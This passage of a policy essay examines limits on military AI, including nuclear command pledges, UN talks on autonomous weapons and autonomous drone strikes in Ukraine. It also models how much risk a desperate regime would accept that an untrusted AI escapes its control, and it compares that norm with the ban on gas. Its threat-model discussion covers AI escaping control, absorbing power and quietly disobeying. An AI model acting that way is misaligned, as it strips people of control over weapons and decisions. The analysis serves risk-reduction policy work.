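Governments have gone furthest on nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, must control the decision to use them. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's AI centre, sees a growing international consensus on this. In War on the Rocks, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who had argued for such a commitment, call the agreement a valuable first step but think much work remains.

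The statement is a political promise without inspectors, and it covers only the decision to launch. A president could keep the promise and still act on a false warning from an AI. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* lists flawed models, data corrupted by an enemy, and cyberattacks among the dangers. The Pentagon also plans to connect its nuclear and conventional command systems, so an enemy's cyberattack on the conventional side could look like an attack on the nuclear arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments must turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

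Nuclear diplomacy is going badly. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) nonetheless suggests that agreements on AI in the nuclear field may have better prospects than other agreements on AI or on nuclear weapons. This is plausible, because many governments expect to gain from better drones, but none gains if a machine starts a nuclear war by mistake.

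States agree much less about other weapons, such as autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. In November 2026 the 128 parties to a UN convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva, where Austria, Brazil and five other countries proposed negotiating binding rules. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough. The parties instead told a group of experts to draft an instrument by 2028 and left open whether it would be binding. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains that the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block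 an agreement.

A broader Biden-era declaration on the responsible military use of AI is also voluntary. The Trump administration has not rescinded it, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

People outside government have called for firmer limits. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. An assembly of Nobel laureates has since issued the Rome Declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, which the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* recommended to readers in August 2026.

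On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, wrote that AI labs should agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also acknowledges that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which would give them a strong reason to ignore the limits in a war.

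On the same day, Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. OpenAI had paused some of its work in September, "at a real competitive cost". Both companies made real sacrifices, but neither was close to collapse. Downes's work on civilian deaths gives reason not to infer much from restraint in easy circumstances.

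| Norm or proposal | What it would restrict | Binding? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China statement, 2024 | AI control over the use of nuclear weapons | No | Nobody |
| American declaration on military AI | Irresponsible military use | No | Nobody |
| UN expert group, 2027–28 | Autonomous weapons | Undecided | Undecided |
| Altman and Brockman, 2026 | How far AI may exceed human ability | Only a proposal | Not specified |

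None of these is a taboo in Tannenwald's sense, because governments openly debate how much autonomy to give their weapons. A machine launching nuclear weapons probably comes closest to being unthinkable.

### Autonomous weapons in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available test of whether fighting loosens limits on military AI. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* reports Ukrainian drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy's account of a 2024 attack near Bakhmut, in which ten AI-controlled drones flew at Russian positions with no connection to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said. People who later flew other drones over the area found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only public evidence for these deaths.

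The Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages. It isn't clear whether those rules applied in 2024, so the attack may not have broken them. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told the outlet that "when facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible". His claim is too strong as a general rule, since several threatened regimes left their gas in storage. Ukraine, too, still formally requires a human check more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion. Hoskins would reply that the check is worth little, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine.

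Russia seems to have done the same. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators examined the wreckage and concluded that AI had chosen the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. Ukraine has an interest in accusing Russia, but its investigators had wreckage to examine, which is better evidence than one engineer's recollection.

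The Russian drone has no link to an operator for the enemy to jam. That advantage is a more likely reason for using it than desperation, because Russia's government was not about to fall. As with Iraq's mustard attacks in 1983, the weapon's usefulness and the lack of an obvious penalty may have been enough reason to use it.

McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that such incentives will remove humans from targeting completely. Even Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, has warned about losing control of military AI, according to 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю*. But activists at the Geneva talks said that armed forces had so far used drones that strike independently only in select instances. No treaty bans these drones, so the war has shown how quickly armies adopt a useful technology, but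 not whether they would break an established prohibition to get it.

### How much risk a losing regime would accept

Gas sometimes blew back on the troops who used it, but it could not take over their army. An untrusted AI might, and the earlier formula for a threatened regime needs another term to include this. V is still the value of staying in power, and S is the penalty that a surviving regime pays. The regime's chance of survival is p0 without the AI and p1 with an AI that stays under control. Let r be the probability that the AI escapes control, and suppose at first that this is exactly as bad for the ruler as overthrow. Using the AI then pays if

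p1(1 − r)(V − S) > p0V

Rearranging gives the highest risk that the ruler would accept:

r < 1 − p0V / (p1(V − S))

Suppose the penalty is 10% of V, and a regime close to collapse has a 10% chance of survival without the AI and a 30% chance with it. Then p1(V − S) is 0.30 × 0.90V, or 0.27V. The regime would use the AI if the chance of keeping control were at least 0.10/0.27, or about 37%, so it would accept up to a 63% risk of losing control. A secure regime would accept no risk, because the penalty alone outweighs the small gain in its chance of survival.

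Losing control of a powerful AI could also be worse than losing a war. The ruler might survive a defeat in exile, and the country would probably survive it too. If loss of control is worse than overthrow by an amount L, the condition becomes

p1(1 − r)(V − S) − rL > p0V

and the highest acceptable risk is

r < (p1(V − S) − p0V) / (p1(V − S) + L)

In the table, "twice as bad" means the fall from survival to loss of control is twice as large as the fall from survival to overthrow, so L = V. "Ten times as bad" means L = 9V.

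| Regime | p0 | p1 | Highest risk if as bad as overthrow | If twice as bad | If ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to collapse | 0.10 | 0.30 | 63% | 13% | 1.8% |
| Losing | 0.30 | 0.45 | 26% | 7% | 1.1% |
| Secure | 0.90 | 0.95 | none | none | none |

As before, the probabilities are illustrative. The formula also treats the regime's control as all or nothing, although a real AI might disobey in small ways for months.

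The ruler's view of losing control matters more here than a moderate change in the penalty. Doubling the penalty to 20% of V lowers the losing regime's limit from 26% to 17%. Making loss of control twice as bad as overthrow, with the penalty still at 10%, lowers the limit to 7%. But a dictator who expects a mob to kill him may think that nothing could be worse than overthrow. Harm to his own people or to other countries enters the formula only if he cares about it.

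He also has to guess r, because nobody can show how an untrusted AI will behave. If the ruler of the losing regime thinks the risk is 10% when it is really 40%, he will use the AI, and his chance of staying in power will fall from 30% to 27%. Idi Amin similarly underestimated the risk when he invaded Tanzania.

### Parallels with gas

Writers on military AI often draw on the history of nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Center, for example, cites the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, who correctly judged a missile warning to be a false alarm. It argues that the lesson is to leave time for human judgment, and that every structural trend in military AI now goes against it. The comparison between AI and gas is an inference from the two wars, and nobody has tested it on a government that handed real power to an AI.

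Rulers who may soon fall give less weight to later punishment, whatever weapon they use, and the penalties for empowering an untrusted AI are weaker than those for using gas ever were. No treaty forbids it in general, and no organisation like the OPCW investigates it. If S is zero, even the secure regime in the table would accept about a 5% risk of losing control, provided that losing control was no worse than being overthrown.

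Iraq used tear gas before lethal agents, and Syria moved from artillery to barrel bombs before it used chemicals. Military AI allows many more intermediate steps. An AI can at first suggest targets, later choose them subject to a human veto, and eventually choose them alone. Ukraine uses AI-assisted interceptors against other drones, which is an easy place to start because few people object when the target is a machine. Small Wars Journal describes a planned battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs a human only at the last step, and argues that the difference between "AI-assisted" and "AI-decided" is disappearing.

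Small steps can add up to a large risk. Suppose a government takes ten steps, each with a 5% risk of losing control that it treats as negligible. If the risks are independent, the combined risk is about 40%, well above the 26% that the losing regime in the table would knowingly accept. The gas ban was clear because any use at all crossed the line. It will be much harder to find a line for AI that soldiers and foreign governments can recognise as easily.

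Routine use of AI could also be harder to reverse than routine use of gas. Iraq could have stopped using gas at any time and still had the same army. A country that relied on AI for air defence might no longer have enough trained people to run it without AI, particularly against an enemy whose systems were as fast as the AI.

Patrons are likely to tolerate an ally's use of untrusted AI, as the United States tolerated Iraq's use of chemical weapons and Russia tolerated Assad's. A government that supplied AI to a threatened ally would not want the ally to lose, and might also want to learn how its systems performed in battle. The ally might also deserve more sympathy than Iraq, which had started its war with Iran. Ukraine, for example, is defending itself against an invasion. Foreign supporters would find it hard to tell such a country to accept more deaths among its soldiers to uphold a norm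 that its enemy ignores.

### Differences and which way they cut

When Iraq first used gas, the Geneva Protocol was more than fifty years old and most people already found gas abhorrent. A norm against empowering untrusted AI has no such history, so it will probably break down more easily. On the other hand, the delegates at The Hague in 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had developed them. Governments may find it easier to give up a technology before it has proved useful in war, which is a reason to agree on limits soon.

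Misuse of AI may also be much harder to detect. Chlorine was convenient for Syria because it had ordinary uses, and AI has far more of them. Even a chlorine attack left injured people and a cylinder, but an order looks the same whether a general or an AI wrote it. A government could keep an officer at the screen and claim that he made the decisions. In *Human rights in the loop*, Crick (2026), a British government adviser writing in a personal capacity about civilian uses of AI, argues that such a person can mask a real transfer of power to the machine. Crick thinks oversight is genuine only if the person can control the system, has the authority to overrule it, and makes decisions that others can contest.

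Secrecy weakens the norm by making punishment less likely. If there is only a one in five chance that anyone will impose the penalty of 10% of V, the losing regime's limit rises from 26% to 32%. A government that wanted to prove its restraint could keep records of who made each decision, but they could be as incomplete as Syria's flight records may have been.

AI may promise far more than gas did. A ruler might believe that a superior AI could paralyse the enemy's networks or outthink its generals. If it would raise the chance of survival from 10% to 60%, rather than to 30%, the regime close to collapse would accept up to an 81% risk of losing control, again assuming that this is no worse than overthrow. The ruler might take that risk even if the belief is false. But commanders also want weapons they can control, and some may refuse to depend on a system they can't predict.

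The enemy's ability to retaliate often seems to have restrained governments from using gas, but it could have the opposite effect with AI. If an enemy empowers an AI, the other side's chance of surviving without one falls. For example, if a losing regime's chance without AI drops from 30% to 20% while its chance with AI stays at 45%, the highest risk it would accept nearly doubles, from 26% to about 51%. Each side could make the other more reckless, even if both would prefer that neither used AI.

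An army that is falling apart may not carry out an order to use gas. Using an AI with direct control of drones or computer networks would require fewer obedient officers, so a ruler whose generals were deserting might find it more attractive. It would also leave fewer people who could object, as Admiral Leahy did in 1945.

A norm against empowering untrusted AI would also be harder to enforce than the one against chemical weapons. The few threats that restrained Assad came from the United States, which was far stronger than Syria. The United States and China lead in AI, and no outside power could threaten either of them in the same way, so they would have to restrain each other or themselves.

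Supply controls might partly make up for this, though they look more promising for the largest AI systems, which need enormous numbers of advanced chips, than for drones. The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia used a small Nvidia computer that isn't sold in Russia but is available from resellers. Iraq similarly bought chemicals through middlemen.

An untrusted AI may harm the government that uses it, and may do so at once, unlike sanctions or a trial. This difference from chemical weapons strongly favours the norm. If a ruler loses control of his own forces, he loses the war he was trying to survive. Chapter 8 of Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) proposes ways to prevent the development of artificial general intelligence, and the subtitle of Aguirre's later essay *Control Inversion* states that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". A ruler who believed this would see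 no advantage in using one, however desperate he was, so r in the formula would be close to 1.

Bystanders would also have more at stake. Iraqi gas never threatened Washington, but an AI that escaped control in one country could damage networks everywhere. Patrons who tolerated gas might therefore refuse to tolerate empowering an untrusted AI. The agreement between Biden and Xi suggests that rivals can agree when both fear the same accident. But a losing government might exploit that fear by threatening to release its AI unless others rescued it.

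### Why the comparison may mislead

Gas is a weapon with known effects that a government either uses or doesn't, while AI is a general technology that governments will use in some form in almost everything they do. A closer precedent for empowering untrusted AI may be the Cold War problem of who could launch nuclear weapons if an attack killed a country's leaders. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could pass this authority to a small crew in a protected bunker. Its planners gave away control in advance because they feared losing the chance to retaliate, and a mistake could have endangered their own country as well as the enemy's.

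People abhor gas because of what it does to its victims, whereas the main objection to empowering untrusted AI is that it is reckless. A well-informed ruler might avoid it out of self-interest, even without a taboo. But the public may never feel the same horror at a dangerous delegation of authority, especially if it saves soldiers' lives and nothing goes wrong at first. If so, it would be a mistake to wait for the public to feel the kind of moral revulsion that supported the norm against gas.

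Still, the central problem of discounted punishment and the reluctance of patrons don't depend on anything peculiar to chemical weapons, so those parts of the comparison are fairly safe. Predictions about how quickly a stigma will form, or how strong it will become, are much less certain.

Unlike the gas ban, a norm against untrusted AI also has to allow for progress. Nerve agents will never become safe for their victims, so the CWC could ban chemical weapons without exceptions. An AI that is untrusted today might earn trust through better testing, so banning it forever would be wasteful. Altman and Brockman want their limits to rise as AI earns that trust. But a losing government could easily exploit this exception by claiming that its own AI is now good enough. Unless someone outside the government has to agree, the decision will be made by the people with the strongest reason to believe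 that claim.
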